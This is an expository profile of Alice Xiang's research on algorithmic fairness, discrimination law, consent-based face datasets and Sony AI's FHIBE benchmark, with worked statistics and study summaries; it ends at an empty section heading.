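# Alice Xiang's work on AI fairness, data consent and AI governance at Sony

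## From data science and law to the Partnership on AI, 2014 to 2020

Alice Xiang is a lawyer and statistician who works on how automated systems treat different groups of people and where those systems' data comes from. As of late 2026, Xiang is Sony's Global Head of AI Governance, a vice president, and the Lead Research Scientist directing a research lab there, according to Sony AI's profile *Alice Xiang*.

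Xiang earned a bachelor's degree in economics and a master's in statistics at Harvard, then a master's in development economics at Oxford. She went to work as a data scientist at a technology company, where she built her first commercial machine-learning model in 2014. She recalled in Sony AI's *Sights on AI* (2024) that she knew her data had biases and left people out, but that no guidelines existed for finding or fixing such problems. That experience led her to Yale Law School, and she has also worked as legal counsel to technology companies.

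Her first job in AI ethics was at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and civil-society groups to develop good practice for AI. She was publishing under its name by September 2019, and in December 2020 the Intel on AI podcast episode *Algorithmic Fairness with Alice Xiang* (2020) introduced her as its Head of Fairness, Transparency, and Accountability Research. Her move to Sony overlaps slightly with this period. Sony AI dates her lab's founding to 2020 but announced it only in May 2021, in *Launching our AI Ethics Research Flagship* (2021). Some of the Partnership-era work therefore came out under a Sony affiliation.

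### Data, bias and a disputed risk score

A machine-learning model learns patterns from past examples, called training data. Developers then check its accuracy on test data, which are examples they held back from the same records. If a company's managers used to promote few women, a model that scores well on that company's test data will also recommend few women for promotion, and developers won't see the problem in its accuracy score.

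Algorithmic bias is a systematic difference in how an automated system treats different groups of people, or in how well it works for them. To find it, a developer must compare results across groups, which requires demographic data such as age, ancestry or gender. Developers often lack this data. Many datasets come from web scraping, the automated copying of material from websites, usually without asking the people who appear in it or own it, and scraped pictures of people rarely come with demographic labels.

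Much of the research on the subject goes back to a May 2016 investigation by the news organisation ProPublica into COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending for American courts. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool had labelled Black people high-risk about twice as often as white people. Equivant, the company behind COMPAS, replied that similar shares of the Black and white defendants labelled high-risk went on to reoffend. As Xiang recounts in *Reconciling Legal and Technical Approaches to Algorithmic Bias* (2021), researchers soon proved that an imperfect tool cannot in general meet both standards when the groups have different recorded rates of reoffending.

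For example, a tool might assess two groups of 100 people. In each group, it catches 70% of the reoffenders, and 70% of the people it flags do reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 50 | 20 |
| Reoffenders the tool flags | 35 | 14 |
| Everyone the tool flags | 50 | 20 |
| Non-reoffenders it wrongly flags | 15 of 50 | 6 of 80 |
| Rate of wrongful flags | 30% | 7.5% |

A person in group A who will never reoffend is four times as likely to get a high-risk label as such a person in group B. The general rule takes a line of algebra. Let *p* be the share of a group that reoffends, *c* the share of reoffenders the tool catches, and *v* the share of its flags that prove right. Correct flags make up *cp* of the group, so all flags make up *cp/v* and wrong flags *cp*(1 − *v*)/*v*. Dividing by the non-reoffenders, 1 − *p*, gives the rate of wrongful flags:

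*c* × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *p*/(1 − *p*)

Even when *c* and *v* are the same in both groups, the rate rises with *p*. A developer can make the two rates equal, but only by making the tool worse in another way. Raising group B's rate to 30% means wrongly flagging 24 people there instead of 6, so only 14 of its 38 flags (37%) would be right. Lowering group A's rate to 7.5% while keeping its flags as reliable as before means catching 17.5% of its reoffenders instead of 70%.

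In a report on such tools, listed in its *Research, Publications & Initiatives*, the Partnership on AI concluded that they were not ready to be used in decisions to incarcerate people. It also set out ten requirements for any jurisdiction considering using one.

### Arrests as a record of crime

In practice, tools like COMPAS predict whether someone will be arrested again. The debate over COMPAS treated this as the same as reoffending, though police do not make an arrest for every crime. Minority groups face a higher risk of arrest, especially for drug and traffic offences, so researchers had come to prefer arrests for violent crime as a less biased measure. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) tested whether this preference was justified in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*. Riccardo Fogliato of Carnegie Mellon University led the study. Xiang was the second of five authors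 and the only one from outside Carnegie Mellon.

They used the FBI's incident-level crime records for 16 states from 2007 to 2016, keeping cases with one offender and one victim, each recorded as Black or White. That left about 3.5 million incidents.

| Offence | Incidents | Arrest rate, White offenders | Arrest rate, Black offenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murder and non-negligent manslaughter | 9,181 | 73% | 67% |
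| Forcible rape | 103,309 | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 101,133 | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 596,324 | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 2,669,399 | 57% | 43% |

Police arrested White offenders more often, the reverse of the pattern for drug offences. Most of the gap came from geography. In Memphis, 89% of simple-assault offenders were Black and 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest. In and around Nashville, the figures were 57% and 54%. Within each area, arrest rates for Black and White offenders were about the same. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that the gap may arise because police put less effort into crimes with Black victims, or because communities with a history of over-policing are less willing to help the police.

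The study does not show that race causes any of this. When the team varied the mix of cases in its statistical model, the estimated effect of the offender's race changed in size and sometimes in direction. The records also leave out unreported crimes, mostly count Hispanic people as White, and in some places may omit incidents that did not lead to an arrest. Despite these limits, the findings are a problem for anyone building a risk score. Only about a quarter of recorded rapes ended in an arrest, so a tool trained on arrests will badly understate the risk that some sex offenders pose, and no single correction for race would fix the data.

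### Inside the companies

Explainability tools are meant to show why a person received a particular score, even a wrong one, for instance by ranking which facts about them most affected the prediction. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019), with Umang Bhatt as first author and Xiang as second of ten, examined who was using these tools. It drew on interviews with roughly fifty people at about thirty organisations. Some twenty were data scientists who did not yet use the tools, and some thirty, mostly from the Partnership's member organisations, could describe real deployments.

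The main users were engineers looking for faults in their own models. In five of the eight deployments the study tabulates, the explanations went to engineers; in the others they went to loan officers, risk analysts and content moderators. None went to the people the models were judging. Interviewees were reluctant to share explanations with them because the explanations often reflected chance correlations that an expert would reject, some took too long to compute, and some could leak private data. The sample was built around members of an AI ethics body, so it probably leans towards organisations that take the matter seriously, which makes the result more discouraging.

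The other obvious remedy is to compare outcomes group by group, but companies were short of the demographic data this requires. For *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* (2020), Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues interviewed 38 practitioners from 26 organisations in video calls of 60 to 75 minutes. Thirty-four of the practitioners worked at for-profit technology companies, and about 80% worked in the United States. McKane Andrus was the lead author and Xiang, listed last, was the senior author. The Partnership paid for the research.

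Almost all participants described access to demographic data as a serious obstacle. Companies that collected their own data usually had users' age and gender. Outside employment, healthcare and parts of finance, few practitioners had data on race, so most never tested for racial bias. One participant who worked in social media said, "Every time we do one of these assessments, people ask, 'Where's race?'"

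Privacy law explained part of the gap. The European Union's data protection regulation treats race as a special category, and many firms preferred not to collect it at all, even where the rules allowed it. The rules could also be arbitrary. Participants said that American law requires mortgage lenders to record demographic data but almost entirely bars lenders from doing so for other credit products. Some banks guessed customers' race from surname and address, and kept the guesses from the engineers who built the models. Companies also feared what a test might find. If a company measured a disparity and had no plan to fix it, a future plaintiff could use the result as evidence, and several participants said that the safest course was not to test.

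The study had only 38 participants, recruited largely through professional networks, so it cannot show how common each obstacle is. Practitioners worried about consent, about users distrusting requests for demographic data, and about the indignity of a firm guessing someone's race. Andrus and colleagues do not conclude that companies should simply collect more of this data, and they leave open when collecting it is justified at all.

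### The legal bind

The fear of liability was reasonable, as Xiang explained in her main solo paper of the period, *Reconciling Legal and Technical Approaches to Algorithmic Bias*. She worried that US courts might let biased algorithms stand and strike down attempts to correct them. The paper was a finalist for the best-paper award at the WeRobot 2020 conference, according to the Partnership on AI, and appeared in the *Tennessee Law Review* in 2021.

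American law recognises two main kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment is intentionally treating someone differently because of a protected attribute such as race or sex. Disparate impact occurs when a practice disadvantages one group more than others, whatever the intent. An employer can defend such a practice as a business necessity, and the plaintiff must then identify a less discriminatory way to meet the same need. Government bodies must also follow the Constitution's Equal Protection Clause, which allows racial classifications only if they are narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest.

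Xiang starts from the technical point that deleting race or sex from the data does not remove bias, because many weak clues to either can combine into a strong one. Amazon revealed in 2018 that it had abandoned a résumé filter after finding that it marked down graduates of women's colleges and penalized the phrase "women's chess club", though nobody had designed it to consider gender. Yet in 2019 the US housing department proposed to shield housing algorithms from disparate-impact claims if they used neither protected attributes nor close substitutes for them. It dropped that language from its final rule in 2020. Xiang and Deb Raji had already objected, in *On the Legal Compatibility of Fairness Definitions* (2019), that the absence of a variable does not show the absence of a causal link.

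Most methods for correcting bias therefore have to use the protected attribute or a stand-in for it. In a hypothetical example from Xiang, reckless drivers like red cars because they are flashy, while some Asian drivers choose red because it is lucky. An insurer's model that uses only the car's colour would overcharge these Asian drivers. Adding ethnicity to the model would make it both fairer and more accurate.

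Courts, however, had grown suspicious of this. Legal scholars distinguish anti-classification, the principle that decisions should ignore protected attributes, from anti-subordination, the principle that law should break down hierarchies between groups even if that means taking account of those attributes. The Supreme Court had moved steadily towards anti-classification. In 2003 it struck down a University of Michigan formula that gave minority applicants 20 of the 100 points needed for admission, and on the same day upheld the law school's practice of weighing race informally among other factors. An algorithm has to express every factor as a number, so it will always look like the formula. Under the cases then in force, an institution also had to show that a racial remedy corrected its own discrimination, not discrimination in society at large.

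The troubling precedent for employers was *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven, Connecticut, threw out a firefighters' promotion exam because no Black candidate would have won promotion. The Court ruled that this was disparate treatment, since the city had no "strong basis in evidence" for fearing a disparate-impact suit. Some computer scientists concluded that nobody may correct a model for bias after training it. Xiang thinks they read too much into the case. The firefighters had spent months and money preparing, which people rarely do for an algorithm, and the Court did not object to the city's efforts at racial balance when it designed the process. Still, she says it is very ambiguous how the Court would view bias correction.

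Xiang's proposed solution is causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what would have happened under other conditions. Courts consider a similar question in discrimination cases, since statutes forbid decisions made "because of" a protected attribute, and in a 2015 Texas housing case the Court demanded a robust causal connection between a policy and a disparity. If a firm found that its managers had promoted women less often than equally qualified men, it could model their decisions about men, apply that model to the women's records to estimate which women they would have promoted on the same terms, and train its algorithm on the corrected history. The firm would be using sex only to cancel an effect of sex, and Xiang argues that a court could regard the result as neutral. She had used a similar approach in 2015 with the statistician Donald Rubin to simulate how minority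 students would fare if universities gave preference by social class.

Zach Harned and Hanna Wallach had proposed a simpler approach in *Stretching Human Laws* (2020), in which the model uses the protected attribute during training but not when it makes decisions. They argue that this complies with employment law. Xiang answers that the approach works mainly by keeping the attribute out of sight, loses some accuracy and fairness, and would fail if a court looked at the training data.

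*Race-Aware Algorithms*, an article in the *California Law Review*, raises a more basic objection to *Affirmative Algorithms* (2020). In the 2020 paper, Daniel Ho and Xiang defend bias correction under the affirmative-action cases on government contracting, provided that an agency ties the correction to its own documented discrimination. *Race-Aware Algorithms* argues that this defense concedes too much by treating a corrected model as discrimination that needs an excuse. It contends that there was never one true model from which the correction departs, and that nobody was entitled to the uncorrected model's results. On this view, gathering better data or redefining the prediction task may not count as discrimination at all. The objection seems right for many corrections, but it applies less to *Reconciling*, where Xiang herself doubts that including a protected attribute in the training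 data amounts to disparate treatment.

The causal proposal has its own weakness. Critics whom Xiang cites, including Issa Kohler-Hausmann, argue that one cannot change a person's race while holding the rest of their life constant. Xiang responds by asking about perception instead, such as whether a firm would have hired a woman if it had believed she was a man. Experimenters can test this with matched résumés under different names. But this narrower question detects only the firm's own bias, and Xiang says most algorithmic bias comes from society's history rather than from the institution using the tool. Correcting for that historical bias would conflict with the courts' refusal to accept societal discrimination as a justification. Xiang also acknowledges that causal estimates from ordinary records depend on assumptions that judges would have to examine case by case.

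When Xiang wrote, no court had ruled on correcting a biased algorithm. In August 2025, *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* still cited her early papers for the mismatch between technical fairness measures and discrimination law, and for their criticism that machine-learning researchers had focused on anti-classification and neglected anti-subordination.

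## Building Sony AI's ethics research lab, 2020 to 2024

Sony AI, Sony's AI research organisation, has researchers in Tokyo, New York, Zurich and elsewhere. In May 2021 Xiang, who had recently arrived from the Partnership on AI, announced that AI ethics would be Sony AI's fourth "flagship", its term for a major research programme.

The lab's other starting date, 2020, apparently reflects work that began before the programme had a name. In a retrospective, Sony AI (2025) said its efforts against bias in datasets began that year.

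In the launch post for Sony AI, Xiang wrote that American companies and European regulators dominated AI ethics, and that Sony, with its games, films, music and cameras, could add a different view. She wanted the lab to combine law with engineering and to study problems that Sony's product teams faced. She warned that no checklist or diagnostic tool would certify a system as completely ethical, because the problems depend on the setting and ethical goals often conflict. As an example, she cited the legal difficulty of obtaining demographic data to check for bias.

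Much of the lab's early research concerned human-centric computer vision, software that analyses images of people, for example to find faces or verify identity. Some of this research was legal as well as technical. In *Regulating Facial Processing Technologies*, Yew and Xiang (2022) examined how Illinois's biometric privacy law applies to face software.

### Being seen and being mis-seen

Xiang set out the conflict between privacy and fairness at length in *Being "Seen" Versus "Mis-Seen"* (2022), an article in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*. She had presented an earlier version at the We Robot conference in September 2021. She calls a person "seen" when developers collect images of their face or body to build or test a system. A person is "mis-seen" when the finished system handles them badly, such as by failing to detect them, mistaking them for someone else, or wrongly flagging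 them for shoplifting. People want neither, but Xiang argues that avoiding being seen can lead to being mis-seen.

The argument begins with the fact that a model makes more mistakes on kinds of people who rarely appear in its training images. Face-recognition models built in Western countries have done better on white faces, and models built in East Asia on East Asian faces. Developers therefore need large, varied and candid image collections. The collections also need to be balanced, because if most women in the training photos are indoors, a model may learn to guess that people indoors are women. Three gender categories, three age groups, five ancestries, five types of scene, three camera angles and two kinds of lighting already make 1,350 combinations to fill.

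Privacy law makes such collections hard to build. Illinois requires companies to get written consent before collecting a scan of someone's face geometry, even if they never use it to identify anyone, and individuals can sue. In 2019 IBM released Diversity in Faces, a dataset meant to reduce bias in face recognition. It used photos from the website Flickr with licences that allowed copying, but the people in them had not agreed to this use. IBM faced lawsuits, as did Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which had used the dataset to make their models fairer. Buying images with consent is expensive. Vendors quoted Xiang up to $40 an image, and Apple says it used over a billion images to train Face ID, its system for unlocking phones.

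Yet leaving people out of the data does not stop anyone from using the system on them. In 2019 police arrested Nijeer Parks, a Black man, after a false face-recognition match. Parks spent ten days in jail and paid nearly $5,000 to defend himself before the case ended for lack of evidence.

The law also treats the two harms unequally. Under statutes like Illinois's, collecting someone's biometric data without consent is a violation in itself, but a person misidentified by a system has a claim only if the mistake causes another legally recognised harm, such as an unlawful arrest. Xiang imagines someone whose phone, train gate, payment terminal and office door all fail to recognise them on the same day. Each failure is too small to support a legal claim, but together they amount to second-class treatment. As a result, companies have a stronger legal reason to avoid collecting data than to fix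 bias.

Xiang's argument for collecting more data is stronger for uses that few people want to ban, such as pedestrian detection in self-driving cars, than for police face recognition. She accepts that banning police face recognition would prevent cases like Parks's without anyone collecting more photos. She also acknowledges that a model's design can cause bias, so more data will not always fix it.

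### Remedies and the surveillance objection

Xiang considers several solutions. Lawmakers could relax privacy rules for images used only to build and test systems, or for demographic data used only in bias audits. A draft of the EU's AI Act, since adopted, contained an exception for bias monitoring and correction. She thinks loosening privacy law has the most serious drawbacks, because people would lose control over what their images are used to build. Developers could instead involve the communities they photograph, but the community for a general-purpose model may be the whole world.

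A trusted third party could collect images with consent and spread the fixed costs, such as drafting consent forms for many countries, over many users. Xiang finds this promising but expects it to take years. Company-run efforts had a poor record. In 2020, Microsoft launched a platform to collect photos from the public. It closed the platform in November 2021 after gathering just over 60,000 photos.

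Technical fixes do not remove the need for consent either. Software has to find a face before it can blur it, and finding it may itself count as processing biometric data. Generators of synthetic faces are trained on real ones. Later research supports her doubts about blurring. *Privacy of Groups in Dense Street Imagery* (2025) used 25 million dashcam images from New York City to show that an outsider can easily infer sensitive group affiliations from obscured pedestrians.

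The boldest proposal is a legal right not to be mis-seen. It could guarantee everyone a minimum level of performance or forbid systems that work much worse for some groups. Government audits or private lawsuits would enforce it. Xiang argues that product-liability law does not fill this role because it mainly covers injury and property damage, and because the industry has no agreed standard of performance. The new right would give companies a reason to fix bias, but she admits it would not solve the problem of obtaining consent.

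One objection is that software that recognises everyone better can also track everyone better. Xiang responds by distinguishing between developing a system and using it. A photo in a training set helps a model learn what faces look like, but does not by itself expose the person in it to surveillance. The danger comes when someone adds the photo to a reference set, the gallery of known faces that a system compares with new images. A federal court made a similar distinction in two suits over IBM's dataset. It dismissed a claim that Microsoft had unlawfully profited from the plaintiffs' biometric data, but let the same claim against Amazon proceed because Amazon might have used the photos as reference images. Xiang adds that much computer vision, such as camera autofocus, does not identify anyone.

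This deals with the risk to the person in the photo, but not the risk from the finished tool. More accurate face recognition is more useful to a police force that already watches some neighbourhoods too closely. Xiang sets aside the question of which uses to ban, so her argument supports collecting diverse data only where people have already accepted the use.

### Measuring skin colour

Xiang wrote the law article alone. Other researchers led the lab's technical studies, and she is the last author on most of them. The studies examined public datasets and other companies' systems, so they do not show how well Sony's own products perform.

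William Thong led the work on skin colour. Researchers had usually tested for bias with the Fitzpatrick scale, a medical system that sorts skin into six types by how it burns or tans in the sun. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru had used it in *Gender Shades* (2018), which found that commercial gender-classification software made more errors on women and on people with darker skin. The scale runs only from light to dark, and its inventor first designed it for white skin.

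Thong, Joniak and Xiang (2023), in *Beyond Skin Tone*, added hue, which runs from red to yellow. They computed both measures from the image itself, using a standard colour system in which *L\** is lightness, *a\** runs from green to red and *b\** from blue to yellow. Hue is the angle

*h\** = arctan(*b\**/*a\**)

Skin with equal red and yellow values has a hue of 45°, and skin with twice as much yellow as red has a hue of 63°. The team counted skin as light if *L\** was above 60 (out of 100) and as yellow if the hue was above 55°. They then measured skin color in two widely used sets of face photos.

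| Skin colour | CelebAMask-HQ (30,000 celebrity photos) | FFHQ (70,000 Flickr photos) |
|---|---|---|
| Light and red | 47% | 53% |
| Dark and red | 19% | 29% |
| Light and yellow | 27% | 13% |
| Dark and yellow | 6% | 5% |

Over four-fifths of the faces in FFHQ fall on the red side, which a developer who checked only for light and dark skin would miss. Two image generators trained on FFHQ produced nearly the same mix.

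The team also tested Twitter's photo-cropping tool, which Twitter had already scrapped in 2021 after evidence that it favoured white faces over Black ones. They gave the tool 22,500 pairs of faces and rated each face as chess players are rated, by which opponents it beat to stay in the picture. The scores implied that a light-skinned face would beat a dark-skinned one about 61% of the time, and a redder face would beat a yellower one about 58% of the time.

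To test cause and effect more directly, Thong and colleagues altered the skin colour in 30,000 celebrity portraits and ran them through commercial services. When they lightened the skin, the share of men whom Amazon's service correctly classified as male fell from 94.8% to 90.7%. When they made the skin redder, the share of unsmiling faces that Microsoft's service correctly classified as not smiling fell from 80.8% to 69.8%. The editing software sometimes also changed the background or the direction of a person's gaze, so skin colour may not explain the whole effect. These figures are for the services as they were in 2023 or earlier and don't show how current ones perform.

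The evidence on face verification, which checks whether two photos show the same person, is weaker. The test used only 1,000 pairs of photos. Across three models, the gaps between light and dark skin or red and yellow skin were about one percentage point at most, which chance could easily produce. One model, ArcFace, did best on dark, yellow skin, the group that the cropping tool had treated worst.

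### Comparing faces without labels

Jerone Andrews led an attempt to describe human variety without sorting people into categories. For *A View From Somewhere* (2023), Andrews, Joniak and Xiang showed online workers three faces at a time and asked which person looked least like the other two. They paid the workers $15 an hour and collected 638,180 judgments from 1,645 of them. The judgments covered 4,921 faces, which can form about 20 billion trios.

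The team then trained a neural network to turn each face into a list of numbers. To get the similarity *s* of two faces, the network multiplies their matching numbers and adds up the results. For faces A, B and C, the predicted probability that a worker will pick C as the odd one out is

exp(*s*<sub>AB</sub>) / [exp(*s*<sub>AB</sub>) + exp(*s*<sub>AC</sub>) + exp(*s*<sub>BC</sub>)]

If A and B have a similarity of 2, A and C of 1, and B and C of 0, the formula gives C a 67% chance, B 24% and A 9%. Training adjusted the lists until these predictions fitted the workers' choices, while pushing unneeded numbers towards zero. Of the 128 numbers available for each face, 22 remained in use, and eight of those nearly duplicated another.

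Workers often disagreed about which face was the odd one out, so a guesser who always named the majority's choice would have been right only 65.5% of the time. The versions of the model that also learned each worker's habits did at least as well. Other workers then looked at faces arranged along each dimension and described what they saw, with answers that included male, female, Black, East Asian, elderly, balding and wide-faced. The model had learned many of the categories that the team had avoided, but it represented them as matters of degree.

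The study's most useful finding is that the workers judged faces differently from one another. The model gave each worker a separate set of weights, showing which facial features mattered most to that person. When the team matched judgments on new faces to the wrong workers, accuracy fell from 61.7% to 52.8%. A simple classifier could also use the weights to tell apart workers of different nationality or ancestry, with a score of 86% to 88%, where chance would give 50%. Dataset builders therefore lose information when they treat annotators as interchangeable, and a narrow group of annotators will build its own view of faces into the data.

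The project still had some of the problems it set out to solve. Andrews and colleagues used age, gender and ethnicity labels that software and crowd workers had guessed to choose a diverse set of faces. They took the faces from FFHQ, whose subjects had not consented. They acknowledge both problems and attribute their use of FFHQ to a shortage of varied, natural-looking images collected with consent. The learned dimensions also predicted traits such as gender about as well as models trained on labels did, so anyone could still use them to sort people by those traits.

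### Rules for collecting images of people

Andrews also led the lab's effort to set out how researchers should collect such images. In *Ethical Considerations for Responsible Data Curation* (2023), Andrews, Zhao and colleagues drew on law, existing guidelines, audits and the history of withdrawn datasets to write recommendations and a checklist. Their advice is mainly for fairness benchmarks, the labelled datasets that developers use to test a finished model for differences between groups, rather than for the much larger datasets used to train models.

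They ask researchers to write down a dataset's purpose, including who may use it and for what, before collecting any data, and to have other researchers review the plan. This should stop teams from inventing a purpose to fit whatever they gathered, and discourage researchers from reusing old data for tests it cannot support. An earlier survey had found that only eight of the 28 computer-vision datasets fairness researchers used between 2014 and 2021 were designed with fairness in mind.

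Andrews and colleagues argue that, contrary to common belief, an open copyright licence is not enough for consent, because it covers the photographer's rights but not the pictured person's separate rights over their biometric data. They want informed consent, given after a plain explanation of the uses and risks, from everyone a viewer could identify. Children must agree themselves and also have a guardian's consent. Curators should remove the whole body and clothing of any bystander who has not consented, because others can sometimes recognise people with blurred faces. Everyone must also have an easy way to withdraw. Xiang had pointed out in her law article that if a curator removes everything that identifies a person, nobody can find that person's images when they ask for deletion.

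To make a dataset diverse, the team recommends asking the people in the images to describe themselves. Curators should ask for their exact age, pronouns and the regions where their ancestors lived, and avoid guessing race or gender. Because the camera, lighting and setting can affect a model's errors, curators should record those too, along with the annotators' backgrounds. Contributors should earn more than the minimum wage where they live, with higher pay for harder tasks. But large payments can pressure poor people into consenting.

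Following these recommendations costs money. For comparison, the team cites GeoDE, a set of 62,000 crowdsourced photos of objects that cost $1.08 an image, or about $67,000, and contained no personal information. At that price, a billion images would cost over a billion dollars, before the extra work that pictures of people require. Andrews and colleagues concede that their advice may not scale to the largest training sets. Sony AI later applied it in FHIBE, its consent-based benchmark of images of people.

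In *Measure Dataset Diversity, Don't Just Claim It*, a 2024 Sony AI paper, Dora Zhao, Andrews, Orestis Papakyriakopoulos and Xiang object that dataset builders use words such as diversity, bias and quality as if their meaning were obvious. The paper won a best paper award at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. They propose using measurement theory, the part of social science that deals with measuring abstract ideas. A researcher must first define the idea, then choose something observable to stand for it, and then check that the two match. One-third of the faces in FFHQ have dark skin by Thong's measure, so the dataset could pass a simple test of skin-tone diversity while containing few people with yellower skin.

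### What stops people from building fair datasets

For *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets* (2024), a team led jointly by Zhao and Morgan Klaus Scheuerman interviewed 30 people from universities and companies who had each built at least one dataset with fairness in mind. The interviews took place between November 2023 and March 2024 and lasted 45 to 60 minutes each.

The interviewees cared about who appears in a dataset, how its builders treat workers, and whether others can inspect and use the result, and they ran into trouble on all three. Cost was a problem at every stage, and having money did not always solve it. One interviewee offered medical experts $75 to $100 an hour to label X-rays and similar scans and still struggled to find them. Another wanted photos from under-represented regions but could not find enough people there to take them, and giving them smartphones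 would have added to the cost. Companies that supply workers sometimes refused to say who the workers were or what they earned, so a curator who paid for fair treatment could not always confirm that the workers received it.

Legal restrictions delayed some datasets and blocked others. One curator spent two years downloading material by hand because the source did not allow scraping. Another built a clinical dataset and then learned that French privacy law prevented its release. Routine quality checks could also make the data less diverse. Filters for correct English removed African-American and Hispanic-American ways of writing, and majority votes among annotators overrode minority opinions. After release, links broke, and curators had no reliable way to find out who was using their data.

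Many interviewees blamed the incentives in their field. One called data "a second-class citizen" in machine-learning research, where new models earn more credit than careful datasets. Zhao and colleagues recommend that funders pay to maintain datasets, that data workers earn at least the local minimum wage, and that researchers get legal guidance they can understand without hiring a lawyer.

The study cannot show how common each obstacle is, and its participants came mostly from North America and Europe. Its design excluded people who had tried to build a fair dataset and given up, so it may understate the difficulty. Some participants had chosen small test sets because they doubted that fair collection could work at the scale of modern training data. Scheuerman, Xiang and others addressed that scale in 2025 with *Responsibly Training Foundation Models*, on the ethics of assembling training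 data for very large AI models.

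## The consent-based image benchmark, 2023 to 2026

In November 2025, Xiang, Andrews and colleagues introduced the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) in the *Nature* paper *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*. With FHIBE, the lab tried to follow its own advice on collecting images of people. The dataset contains 10,318 photos of 1,981 people from 81 countries or areas, who consented and were paid. Xiang led the project and is the first of 25 authors.

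In AIhub's *Interview with Alice Xiang* (2025), Xiang traced the idea to her time at the Partnership on AI, where she saw a "catch-22" in which developers who wanted to make a model fairer had to test it on images collected without consent. Xiang and colleagues reviewed 27 datasets used for fairness tests. Most had been scraped from the web, and their creators had withdrawn seven. Only four mentioned consent, and those had other drawbacks. Casual Conversations v2 and the Chicago Face Database mostly show people from the shoulders up, facing the camera, so they cannot test software that traces a whole body. Developers who rejected both the scraped and the narrow datasets could use a private one that outsiders cannot inspect, or not test at all.

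### How the team built it

Sony AI began collecting images in April 2023, after an outside ethics board had approved the plan. It hired companies that recruit and pay online workers. Hutiri and Hoag (2025) report in *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* that participants had to be adults and pass a short English test. They could not live in mainland China, in countries under US sanctions, or in California, Illinois, Texas or Washington. Illinois has the strictest American biometric privacy law, which Xiang had studied. FHIBE therefore shows that a company can collect such images under European law, but leaves open whether it can do so under Illinois law.

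Before signing up, participants learned the pay range, that their photos would be public, and that strangers might misuse them, for instance to make deepfakes. The recruiting companies were not allowed to reward people for bringing in friends or to help participants through the forms, in case anyone felt rushed. Everyone identifiable in a photo then had to sign a consent form designed to meet the EU's data protection regulation. They could withdraw at any time and keep their payment.

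Each person could submit up to ten photos, including old ones. They reported their age, pronouns, ancestry, skin tone and hair, and described what they were doing and where. The team asked for pronouns because people usually share them more openly than their gender identity or sex. It also asked about height, weight, disability and pregnancy to check the dataset's variety, but published only totals for these. Paid annotators marked as many as 33 points on each body and face, such as the left elbow, and traced the outlines of 28 kinds of body part and clothing.

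An image generator painted over bystanders, licence plates and other private details in about a tenth of the images, and staff checked every image by hand. The team ran models for four tasks on the images before and after this editing and found no significant difference in the models' scores.

The recruiting companies had to pay at least the local minimum wage for the estimated time, and the median person photographed earned 12 times that rate. That pay is generous, but 71.5% of the images come from lower-middle-income economies, where pressure to consent, which Andrews and colleagues had warned about, is a real concern.

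The team rejected most of the 28,703 photos collected. It excluded 6,868 for poor quality or for breaking the project's rules, 5,855 for faulty consent or copyright forms, and 3,848 because the person who sent them might not be the person in them.

Anyone may download FHIBE for free after registering and accepting Sony's terms. Users may not train models on it, except tools for detecting or reducing bias, and may not try to identify anyone. They also may not use it to evaluate law-enforcement tools, which rules out auditing the kind of police face recognition that led to Nijeer Parks's arrest.

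### Comparing groups

The team ran existing models on eight tasks: detecting people, outlining them, tracing their poses, detecting faces, outlining facial features, verifying identity, reconstructing faces and sharpening blurry ones. For every task except verification, which gives no score for a single image, it compared intersectional groups, meaning people who share several attributes such as age band, pronoun, ancestry and skin tone. It measured the gap between the best and worst groups as

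*D* = 1 − (median score of the worst group) / (median score of the best group)

A *D* of 0 means no gap. The team used only groups with at least ten people, and only gaps that passed a significance test adjusted for the number of comparisons.

The supplement to *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* reports a widest gap (*D*) of 0.38, for the face detector MTCNN, which did worst on "he/him" subjects aged 60 or over with brown skin and best on those aged 18 to 29 with very light skin. The difference looks smaller in the averages, where MTCNN scored 0.69 for all subjects aged 18 to 29 and 0.64 for those aged 60 or over. A detector's score for one face is the share of ten accuracy thresholds that its box passes, so it moves in steps of 0.1, and a *D* of 0.38 fits medians of 0.5 and 0.8. Picking the best and worst of many small groups also tends to exaggerate the difference.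 Posture mattered as much as any demographic combination, since MTCNN also had a gap of 0.38 between people lying down and people swimming.

Across the models, performance tended to be best for younger people, people with lighter skin and people of Asian ancestry, and worst for older people, people with darker skin and people of African ancestry. There were many exceptions. In one comparison, MTCNN performed best on light-skinned "she/her" subjects of African ancestry and worst on "he/him" subjects of European ancestry with tan skin. Xiang and colleagues conclude that developers need to test each model separately. Pose-tracing models showed almost no gap, with average scores of 0.98 or 0.99 for nearly every group.

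The team used the detailed labels to look for causes. RetinaFace, another face detector, did worse on "he/him" subjects partly because more of them were bald. Software that outlines facial features did worse on older people, largely because it handled grey and white facial hair poorly.

The gap was larger in face verification. Each model was tested at a threshold where it wrongly matched one in a thousand pairs of photos of different people, and the test counted how many pairs of photos of the same person it accepted.

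| Model | "She/her" subjects | "He/him" subjects |
|---|---|---|
| FaceNet (2015) | 60% | 82% |
| ArcFace (2019) | 87% | 98% |
| CurricularFace (2020) | 97% | 99% |

The team traced the gap to hairstyles, which varied more among "she/her" subjects. This suggests that developers could reduce the gap by making the model less sensitive to hair, without collecting more photos of women. Doing so would also ease the conflict between privacy and fairness that Xiang had described in her law article. However, the gap shrinks with each newer model and almost disappears on IMDB-WIKI, a scraped set of actors' photos, where ArcFace accepted 66% of pairs for both women and men. Either FHIBE reveals a weakness that tests on the actors' photos miss, or the size of the gap depends heavily on which photos a tester uses.

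### The conflict with FACET

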